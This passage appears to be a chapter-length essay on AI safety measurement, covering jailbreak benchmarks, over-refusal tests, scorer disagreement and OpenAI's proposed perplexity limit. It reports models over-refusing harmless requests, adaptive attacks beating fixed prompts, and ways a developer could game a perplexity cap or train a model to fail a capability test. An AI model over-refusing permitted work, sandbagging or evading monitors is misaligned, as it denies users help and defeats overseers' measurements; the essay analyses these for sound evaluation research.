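Attack researchers have since turned largely to language models, where Rando and colleagues think robustness is harder to measure. A classifier has failed if it gives the wrong label, but there is no formal definition of a harmful answer. There is also no natural equivalent of the 8/255 limit, because an attacker can type anything. People often find stronger attacks than programs do, so developers can't rely on an automatic test like AutoAttack. Companies also change their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. An attack success rate for a language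 model therefore depends on many more of the tester's choices than robust accuracy does.

Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of such work may produce no meaningful progress. They think it is worth demonstrating real dangers even when researchers can't measure them exactly. For scientific understanding, they recommend small, formal problems like the one for images. They want each paper to make clear whether it aims to demonstrate a danger or to advance scientific understanding.

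They also consider the opposite view, that the field is finally working on real security instead of toy problems. This is roughly what Gilmer and colleagues had asked for. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that the worst case has barely improved. Poor evaluation methods weaken this claim less than one might expect, because a single successful attack is enough to show that a model can fail. Showing that a defence works is much harder, and a precise rule helps most with that.

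### What the measure displaced

Researchers probably neglected more realistic attacks. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty recent papers that followed the small-change rule, and found that hardly anyone had explored larger changes that leave a picture's content intact. But there is little evidence that the rule displaced existing work. Gilmer and colleagues complained that the new researchers had ignored older research on attacks against spam filters, malware detectors and intrusion detectors, but they did not say that this research had lost its funding or its audience. Many of the newcomers were interested in neural networks and might never have worked on spam anyway.

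The narrowing of methods is clearer. The top ten models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard all use a version of the WideResNet network design, and Croce and colleagues noted that the best entries were all variants of adversarial training. The leaderboard's exclusions may have contributed, but researchers had good reason to abandon most of the alternatives, which had failed when Athalye and colleagues re-tested them.

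The measure seems to have done more to correct the field than to crowd out other work. Athalye and colleagues could refute the 2018 defences because the papers had stated exact limits for the attacker, and a vaguer claim of "security" would have been much harder to disprove. Researchers had used the measure for years while publishing false results, and it became dependable only when outsiders attacked the defences and RobustBench's organisers took over the scoring. The leaderboard did not keep researchers on the problem until they had solved it, since many moved on to language models while the best defence still failed on about a quarter of CIFAR-10's pictures.

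## Language models: refusal rates and attack success rates

Most safety benchmarks for language models rely on a judge because there is no formal definition of a harmful answer. Each benchmark contains a list of requests that a model should decline. Testers send each request to the model, and the judge, usually another language model, labels the answer acceptable or harmful. The score is the percentage of answers that receive a given label.

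The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. When testers disguise or reword requests to get past the model's safeguards, they usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. The two rates need not add up to 100%. If a model declines 150 of 200 requests, gives harmful help with 30 and rambles in reply to the other 20, its refusal rate is 75% and its attack success rate is 15%.

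### HarmBench

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) aimed to make research on automated attacks comparable. They found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers, so nobody could tell which attacks worked best. Under those papers' scoring rules, changing how much text a model could write before being stopped could change the attack success rate by up to 30%, so HarmBench fixes that length for everyone.

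The benchmark lists 510 harmful behaviours, based on the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. They cover seven subjects: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities and general harm. Two hundred are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a background document and 110 with an image. Mazeika and colleagues removed requests that many people would make for good reasons, such as writing encryption software.

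For a behaviour y, the attack success rate is

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here xᵢ is one of the N prompts an attacker tries, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer, and c is the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. For most behaviours the judge is a version of Meta's Llama 2 that Mazeika and colleagues trained for the task. They checked that it could correctly classify difficult cases, such as an answer that starts with a refusal and then complies, which many earlier judges had misclassified. For copyright, a program checks whether the protected text appears in the answer.

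An attack counts as a success if the model clearly tried to comply, even if its instructions or code would not work. This prevents a model from looking safe just because it is incompetent. The score therefore measures whether a model tries to help with harm, and may overstate how much harm the help could do.

Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. No attack worked well against all the models, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones from the same family. They also trained a model to resist one automated attack. That attack succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against a Llama 2 model of the same size. The training helped less against other kinds of attack. Image classifiers trained against small pixel changes had the same limitation.

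### AILuminate

HarmBench is public, and Mazeika and colleagues can only ask developers not to tune their models on its test portion. AILuminate is closer to DARPA's common task method. It comes from MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics that runs AI benchmarks. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), more than 100 researchers and engineers worked to fix flaws in an earlier version, some of which could have given people a false sense of safety.

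*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for which MLCommons keeps 12,000 test prompts secret and offers developers a separate practice set of the same size. Each set has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, hate, privacy and defamation. Some prompts represent naive users who ask directly and others represent users who try a simple excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher, but none represent expert attackers.

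Several language models judge the answers together. MLCommons doesn't reveal which ones, so that developers can't use the same models to filter out answers that would lose marks. It can also ban a system from the benchmark if the developer has tuned it to refuse the tested topics.

The grades depend mainly on a comparison with a reference system. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with openly available weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. Suppose the reference score is 240 unacceptable answers to the 12,000 prompts, or 2%. The grades would then work as follows.

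| Grade | Rule | Unacceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of answers | 0–12 |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference | 13–120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | 121–359 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference | 360–719 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference | 720 or more |

If small open models improved and the reference fell to 120 unacceptable answers, a system with 240 would drop from Good to Fair without having changed. This keeps pressure on developers, but "Good" then describes a system's standing among its competitors. A hospital or school can't learn from the grade whether 240 unacceptable answers are too many.

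MLCommons tuned the judges to miss as few violations as possible, so they wrongly flag many acceptable answers. The reference has the same bias, which limits the effect on grades, but Ghosh and colleagues warn that a system's margin of error can still span more than one grade.

Some scoring rules do not match what most people would call safety. For medical, legal, financial and election advice, the judges check whether an answer gives advice and whether it includes a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is true. Dangerous medical advice could therefore pass if it included a suggestion to consult a doctor.

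Testing with fixed prompts also reveals little about how a model withstands persistent attackers. In an exploratory study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval revised its prompts in response to a model's answers and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. MLCommons has since released a draft benchmark that measures how much results worsen under deliberate attack. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, nearly every system scored lower under attack, and some fell by a full grade or more.

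### A model that refuses everything

A model that answers every message with "Sorry, I can't help with that" has a 100% refusal rate on harmful requests and an attack success rate of zero. MLCommons would rate it Excellent if it were allowed to enter, even though it also refuses every harmless request. The hospital program that flags every message as urgent gets its perfect score in the same way.

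To expose such models, testers also need harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill a Python process" (stop a computer program) or where to buy "a can of coke". It also contains 200 unsafe questions, made by slightly editing the safe ones. The table gives the share of each set that a model refused outright. The first row is the imaginary model, and "safety instructions" means text before the user's question that tells the model to be careful.

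| Model | Unsafe questions refused | Safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 with its original safety instructions | 99.5% | 38% |
| Llama 2 without them | 97.5% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 97.5% | 6.4% |
| Mistral 7B with safety instructions | 87.5% | 9.6% |
| Mistral 7B without them | 23.5% | 0.8% |

The useless model scores best in the first column, and Llama 2 scores two points higher than GPT-4. The second column shows that Llama 2 gained this lead by refusing about six times as many safe questions as GPT-4. It refused 24 of 25 questions that used violent words in an obviously safe setting, such as a video game. Röttger and colleagues think the models were reacting to individual words rather than the meaning of the whole question.

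Combining the columns into a single score requires deciding how many refused requests for recipes are as bad as one answered request for a weapon. That depends on who uses the model and for what. Röttger and colleagues consider some over-refusal reasonable for the sake of safety, since it doesn't obviously cause harm. Developers and buyers need to see both numbers to choose their own weighting.

Here the second metric helped correct the first. Meta removed Llama 2's original safety instructions after an early version of the study and other criticism. Mistral added the version with safety instructions after Röttger and colleagues shared examples of its model complying with unsafe requests.

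Developers now often report over-refusals as well as refusals of malicious requests. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that, on cybersecurity-related coding tests, its Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more often. The refusal rate on malicious requests alone would have shown only the improvement.

An over-refusal rate covers only the kinds of harmless request included in the test. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the independent tester Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Both results can be right because they concern different subjects. Anthropic wrote in its report on the next version, Fable 5.1, that its safeguards would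 continue to block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution".

### What 210 safety benchmarks measure

HarmBench and AILuminate are fairly typical. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) tested only risks that their makers had defined in advance. Another 33 searched for new ways to trigger familiar failures. Five drew on well-documented machine learning problems that safety tests usually ignore, such as unfamiliar data, and only two used methods that might reveal risks nobody had foreseen. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as indicative.

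Testing for known risks is reasonable in itself. Car makers crash-test for collisions they already know about, and nobody can score a benchmark without some idea of what counts as a wrong answer. People go wrong when they treat a good score as evidence about risks the benchmark doesn't cover.

Scoring is a more serious weakness, because most benchmarks count failures without weighing their severity. Yu and colleagues found that 166 benchmarks (79%) used pass or fail rates as their main or only measure. Suppose two models each fail on 10 of 1,000 requests. One produces ten offensive jokes, while the other produces nine and workable instructions for a weapon. Both score 99%. The word error rate had the same defect. Only 36 benchmarks graded the severity of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for their scale.

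Pass rates also ignore how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using refusal rates from one benchmark and a collection of real chatbot conversations called WildChat. Two results in their table do not follow from the formula and put violence ahead of sexual content. The last column here gives the correct products.

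| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Unrefused requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The model refuses a slightly higher share of sexual requests than of violent ones, but it still answers about six times as many sexual requests because users make far more of them. The formula is accurate only if people's real requests are as easy to refuse as the test prompts, which is doubtful. It also leaves out severity, and 11 bad answers about self-harm could easily do more damage than 9,014 about sex.

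In a second illustration, Yu and colleagues add severity and the number of users. They tested chatbots on invented mental-health conversations in which the user is an American teenager. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for the OpenAI model, largely because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. This difference shows why a regulator and a parent might want different numbers from the same test, although the estimates are rough, based on several assumptions, and not counts of actual injuries.

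### Does one property explain the HarmBench score?

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) used methods that psychologists apply to exams to test whether a HarmBench score measures one thing, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, as people often assume. It used the results of 81 models from HELM Safety, a Stanford project that averages several safety benchmarks. Three of the project's four datasets on harmful requests were too easy to be useful, since models passed 92–94% of the items on average. On the fourth, HarmBench, they passed 67%, which left enough variation to study, and the analysis covered 398 of its text requests.

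If a single tendency to refuse explained the results, a standard exam model should predict them well:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the difficulty of the request, and a is how sharply the request separates models that tend to refuse from those that don't. If θ is one unit above b, the chance of a pass is 73% when a is 1 and 88% when a is 2. Because each request has its own difficulty, researchers can explain why a model passes easy requests and fails hard ones without assuming a second property.

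Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results, fitted several such equations to the rest, and used them to predict the hidden ones. The best equation with one property gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of about 72%. An equation with three properties, one each for plain requests, requests with a background document and copyright requests, raised this to 77% and did better in all five random splits of the data. An equation with seven properties, one for each subject, did only slightly better than the one with three.

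Copyright was the clearest outlier. Models that did well on plain requests also tended to do well on requests with a document (a correlation of 0.79), but the correlation between plain requests and copyright was only 0.45. Stewart and colleagues think this is because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues had already found that attacks on copyright succeeded more often against the largest models, and they suspected that the smaller ones couldn't reproduce the texts.

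Without the copyright items, two properties predicted the results only slightly better than one. An average of the remaining items is therefore a tolerable summary of how readily a model refuses. If the copyright items were included, the average would also depend on how much the model has memorised.

The mixture can also distort comparisons between companies. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall scores and found 13 requests on which one company's models still did better than expected. When they matched models separately on each of the three types of request, only one such request remained. They caution that separate matching could have hidden real differences. The sample was small (21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models), and models from the same company resemble one another. HELM Safety uses different judges from HarmBench, so HarmBench's original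 scoring might give a different pattern.

### Swapping the prompts and the scorers

Each benchmark combines a set of prompts with a way of scoring the answers, so when two benchmarks disagree it is hard to know which part is responsible. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the two. They took five benchmarks based on major developers' usage policies and scored the answers to each set of prompts with all five scoring methods, making 25 combinations. They tested 13 openly available models and gave every scorer the same answers, so random variation in the models could not explain any disagreement between scorers.

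The table shows how the five scorers rated answers to the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer | What it looks for | Rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any sort of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 45% |
| HarmEval | Any ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A clear breach of policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

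A developer could thus report a rate of 12% or 97% for the same answers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat the judge model, its instructions and the threshold as one package, so their design can't fully separate the effect of the judge from that of the scoring rule. But StrongREJECT, HarmEval and HEx-PHI all used the same judge, GPT-4o mini, and their rates still ranged from 29% to 45%. Those differences must come mostly from the instructions and the scoring rule.

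Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points for scorers and 9.9 for prompts. The pattern held for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive. The safer conclusion is that both choices matter a great deal.

The models' rankings varied less at the top and bottom than in the middle. Google's Gemma 2 was among the three safest in every combination ranked, and two models whose safety training had been deliberately removed were always among the four least safe. In the middle, one model adapted for finance moved across nine positions. As with ImageNet, the large differences between models persisted when the test changed, but many of the small ones did not.

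Agreement also varied by subject. For fraud, different benchmarks ranked the models similarly, with an average correlation of 0.84. For privacy the average was only 0.29, and a benchmark's privacy ranking correlated more with its own rankings for other harms (0.69) than with another benchmark's privacy ranking. Many of the disputed answers discussed a sensitive topic without giving practical help. For instance, some scorers flagged any substantial explanation of how a data breach exposes private information, while others flagged only usable steps.

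Over-refusal tests also disagree. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite earlier research in which one model's refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58% depending on the benchmark. Translation researchers faced a similar problem and began testing their metrics against human ratings every year. Khan and Hadfield-Menell propose similar regular checks for safety, testing the judges against current models' answers.

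### Catching regressions and comparing developers

These benchmarks can be useful even if a score does not prove that a model is safe. Ghosh and colleagues recommend AILuminate for setting a baseline and tracking changes, which mainly requires the test to stay the same. If a developer tests an old and a new version of a model with the same prompts and judge, an overly strict judge will usually be too strict with both. A sudden fall in the score is then worth investigating, even if it is unclear what the exact percentage means.

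For example, Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed that the new models handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by changing its chatbot's instructions, and said it was working on a fix in training. Without the tests, the company might have learned of the change from its users. Even a benchmark that nearly every model passes can reveal a regression like this, but only if its prompts cover the behaviour that got worse.

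Comparing developers requires someone to test all their models in the same way, as MLCommons does with AILuminate. On MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* page, two Claude 3.5 models score Very Good, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro score Good, and OLMo 7B, an older model included as a control, scores Poor. None of the 15 systems scores Excellent. Mistral Large rises from Fair to Good when it runs with a filter on its output.

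Such comparisons work best when the models differ a lot. Stanford HAI reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, so a buyer can learn little from how the leaders rank. Figures that developers publish about their own models are even harder to compare. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) credit HarmBench and StrongREJECT with standardising important parts of safety testing. But they found no full set of safety tests that developers applied consistently, and companies still differed in their judges, assumptions about attackers and the number of attempts they allowed.

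## Perplexity: a proposal to limit AI by one number

A developer whose model does badly on HarmBench or AILuminate can still release it and train a more capable one. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits that could require developers to stop. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), suggested that AI laboratories set common limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, "and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they had improved their understanding and monitoring of their models by some agreed amount.

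Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) can become. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

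### How to calculate perplexity

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. To calculate perplexity, testers take a text the model has not seen and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. Suppose the text is "ships reached port early" and each word is one token.

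| Token | Probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| ships | 1/8 | 2.08 |
| reached | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| port | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| early | 1/4 | 1.39 |

The last column averages 1.39, so the perplexity is the exponential of 1.39, or about 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1. Laboratories usually publish the average itself, here 1.39, which they call the log-perplexity or loss. Lower is better for both measures. DARPA's speech researchers used perplexity in much the same way to describe their grammars.

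The score depends on how the software divides the text into tokens. If it splits "early" into "ear" and "ly", the model might give "ear" a probability of 1/4 and then be certain of "ly". The total is still 5.55 but is now spread over five tokens, so the loss falls to 1.11 and the perplexity to 3.0, although the model is no better. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make its models look closer to any limit than they are. People at OpenAI replied that this is easy to adjust for. One way is to divide the total by the number of characters, which gives 0.23 in the example however the words are split.

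The choice of text is a bigger obstacle, because some texts are much easier to predict than others. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains that OpenAI has tested its models since GPT-3.5 on its own code, which it keeps out of their training data. Anthropic uses its own code too. Outsiders can therefore compare how fast the two companies' losses are falling, but not the losses themselves. DARPA had a similar problem in March 1987, when each laboratory scored its own speech recogniser, and solved it by giving everyone the same scoring program. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily make one dataset for all the companies.

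### Why OpenAI chose it

Perplexity is easy to measure. The text itself supplies the right answers, so the test needs no answer key and no judges, whose disagreements affect refusal tests. Perplexity is also continuous, so loss can keep falling by small amounts, whereas a benchmark with a pass mark stops being informative once nearly every model passes. Loss has a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and Pachocki lists the floor's unknown level among the proposal's difficulties. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

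Loss generally falls as developers train larger models on more data, but it also falls when they find more efficient training methods. A limit on computing power would miss the second kind of progress. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, and often far fewer. backslashN fears this undermines agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models.

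Pachocki published OpenAI's losses along with his proposal. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these losses for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at around 0.76. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

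Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the acceleration might be partly an artefact. The blog's author doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of test data, and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

### What loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published his own company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. He first objects that a limit based on loss ignores the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such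 as writing code or solving science problems.

The table shows some of Kaplan's figures, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. The last column is Anthropic's internal capability index, on which higher is better.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If the laboratories had agreed on a limit of 0.89 when these models were new, it would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

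The index is Anthropic's own, but other evidence agrees with it. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and infers that nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss did not start falling faster until 2026. Before the proposal, Caputo (2025), a lawyer, warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new AI laws mostly assumed that capability comes from larger-scale pretraining, just as companies were finding other ways to improve their models.

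The recent figures are more favourable to OpenAI, since loss has been falling quickly again. Reinforcement learning may also eventually need better pretrained models to build on, in which case a limit on loss would slow both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think this is unclear. They find it plausible that further training could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build even more capable systems despite the limit.

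*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that, even as a measure of prediction, perplexity does not always identify the more accurate model. Suppose one model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001. Its top choice is right three times out of four, but the 0.001 raises its perplexity to 6.1. A more cautious model gives them 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. If it gives a wrong token a higher probability in each of the last two places, its top choice is right only twice, yet its perplexity is 2.4. Such cases may matter little over millions of tokens, but they show that a limit on perplexity is not exactly a limit on how often a model is right.

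### Gaming a limit

A limit on perplexity would give developers a reason to make a model look worse than it is, which is usually easier than making it look better, as a developer cheating on a leaderboard would. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter "Z". It could be extremely capable, but if it gives "Z" a probability of zero and the test text contains a "Z", its perplexity is infinite.

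A less extreme version would be enough to get round a limit. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.76, and one token in a hundred is a symbol to which it gives a probability of 1/4. Its developer trains it to give that symbol a probability of one in a million. The loss rises by (13.82 − 1.39)/100, or about 0.12, to 0.88. By this measure the model is now slightly worse than GPT-4.5, although it has lost only the use of one symbol.

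An auditor would probably notice a trick this crude. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give a suspect model extra training to see whether hidden abilities return. They worry more about cases where it isn't clear what counts as cheating. A company might have good technical reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once or fill in gaps, or to use data that happens to make the test text harder to predict. Kaplan also objects that laboratories could shift the number by changing how they train the model or format the test.

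Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be trivial, but thinks most other plausible metrics would be easier to game. A developer could also game a capability test, for example, by training a model to fail it. Perplexity is most useful if an independent party runs the test and can inspect the training, but OpenAI has not proposed such a party. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan does raise the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories.

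### A trigger for safety duties

O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that perplexity reveals little about misuse or autonomy, and nothing about what a model will do when given access to other software. This objection would be decisive against a measure of safety, but OpenAI proposes using perplexity as a measure of capability, to decide when safety duties begin. A building code might similarly require a second staircase in buildings above a certain height. Height is a poor measure of fire risk, since a tall concrete tower may be safer than a low wooden house, but it is easy to check and roughly indicates when the extra staircase is worth having.

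A leaderboard only needs to rank systems correctly, and ImageNet's ranking largely held up on new photographs. A limit would depend on the scores themselves, and ImageNet's did not hold up. If the laboratories agreed on a limit of 0.70, one that tested on slightly easier text would reach it too early, and one that tested on harder text would reach it too late. Errors would also have greater consequences, because a misleading leaderboard credits the wrong team, while a badly placed limit either holds back a harmless model or lets a dangerous one through.

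Nobody knows where to set the perplexity limit. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. This doesn't trouble Larsen and colleagues, because they think safety methods are already inadequate and developers should slow down now. It is a serious problem for anyone who wants to stop only when a model is about to become dangerous.

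The rule for lifting a limit is even less developed. Pachocki suggests that developers might first have to find a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects the main current methods of checking models to become less reliable as models improve. But deciding whether the successor worked would take a safety test, not a perplexity measurement. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon be able to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

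### Where a binding limit might send research

Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which he writes "may be a more dangerous path." In pretraining a model learns to predict what people wrote, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns to do whatever earns the reward, which may not be what its developers wanted. Goodhart's law then applies to the training itself. The incentive Kaplan describes is real, but laboratories moved heavily into reinforcement learning without a cap. Since nobody has tried a cap, it is hard to say how much difference it would make.

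A limit might also lead companies to stockpile improvements, because their researchers could keep finding better pretraining methods that the companies weren't allowed to use in training. If someone stole this work, or the limit ended, capability could jump. Larsen and colleagues point out that nearly every way of slowing AI has some version of this problem. They would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well. Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power or require a delay before companies deploy new models.

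Kaplan proposes instead to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed publishing how much of this research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A laboratory would find it harder to game all of these measures at once. But the measures can conflict, and laboratories would then have to agree on which of them should stop a training run, whereas a limit on one number is easy to state.

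Larsen and colleagues considered whether a perplexity limit might crowd out better rules. They concluded that it would probably do more good than harm, since companies could add to a standard once they had one. They still ranked the limit below other ways of slowing development.

A limit could also move money towards safety research. If companies could exceed it only by getting better at monitoring their models, a company that had reached it would have a strong commercial reason to fund monitoring research. It would also have a reason to prefer whichever method met the agreed standard soonest, so the wording of that standard could affect safety research more than the perplexity figure would.

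## Has AI safety research narrowed around its benchmarks?

In 2022, when AI safety had few benchmarks, some researchers called for many more, partly because they expected benchmarks to change what people worked on. There are now about two hundred. If they are as influential as their advocates hoped, they could have narrowed safety research, as Koch and Peterson think benchmarks narrowed AI research in general. Many safety benchmarks resemble one another, but there is not yet good evidence that they have crowded out other kinds of safety work.

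### The case for a single number

Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, drafted its advice article *Devising ML Metrics* in 2022 with his colleague Thomas Woodside. The article begins, "Metrics drive the ML field," and they conclude that anyone who wants to popularise a new subfield has to define its metrics.

Hendrycks and Woodside's advice on designing benchmarks is mostly practical. A benchmark should produce one number even if it covers several different subjects, because researchers may not want to report eight scores and readers won't remember them. It should be hard enough that current systems do badly, since researchers who see scores of 90% assume that little is left to do. It should never need updating, so that scores stay comparable over time. It should also do without human judges, who are expensive. Hendrycks and Woodside think that needing people to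 score the results suggests nobody has worked out what good performance is.

Word error rate and BLEU both became popular because anyone could calculate them easily and compare the result with everyone else's. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledge that researchers can exploit a benchmark's quirks, and that solving a benchmark doesn't mean solving the problem behind it.

A single number can also hide where the differences between models come from. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists results for six developers' models on the five tests that HELM Safety averages. The table shows three of them, where the best possible score is 1.

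| Model | HarmBench | Average of the other four tests | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

HarmBench accounts for the whole difference in overall score between GPT-5 and Gemini, and for about four fifths of the difference between GPT-5 and Grok-4. Someone who saw only the overall scores might think Gemini was slightly worse at everything.

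Duan (2022), in *Race to the Top*, argued that safety benchmarks would show which lines of research were making progress and give researchers a professional reason to work on safety. Duan thought benchmarks might work especially well in China, because competition over them crosses borders and seems less political than other ways of raising the subject. Benchmarks would also give auditors and regulators something to measure, so less would depend on an individual inspector's judgement.

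Duan thought it a lesser worry that building benchmarks would take researchers away from solving the problems themselves, since solving a problem requires some way of recognising progress on it. Duan also expected bad benchmarks to do little lasting harm, because critics could easily point out their faults. The second view looks optimistic given the older programmes. Researchers used the KDD Cup data for nearly a decade despite its duplicates, and most translation researchers kept relying on BLEU long after Callison-Burch and colleagues described its biases.

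### What developers advertise

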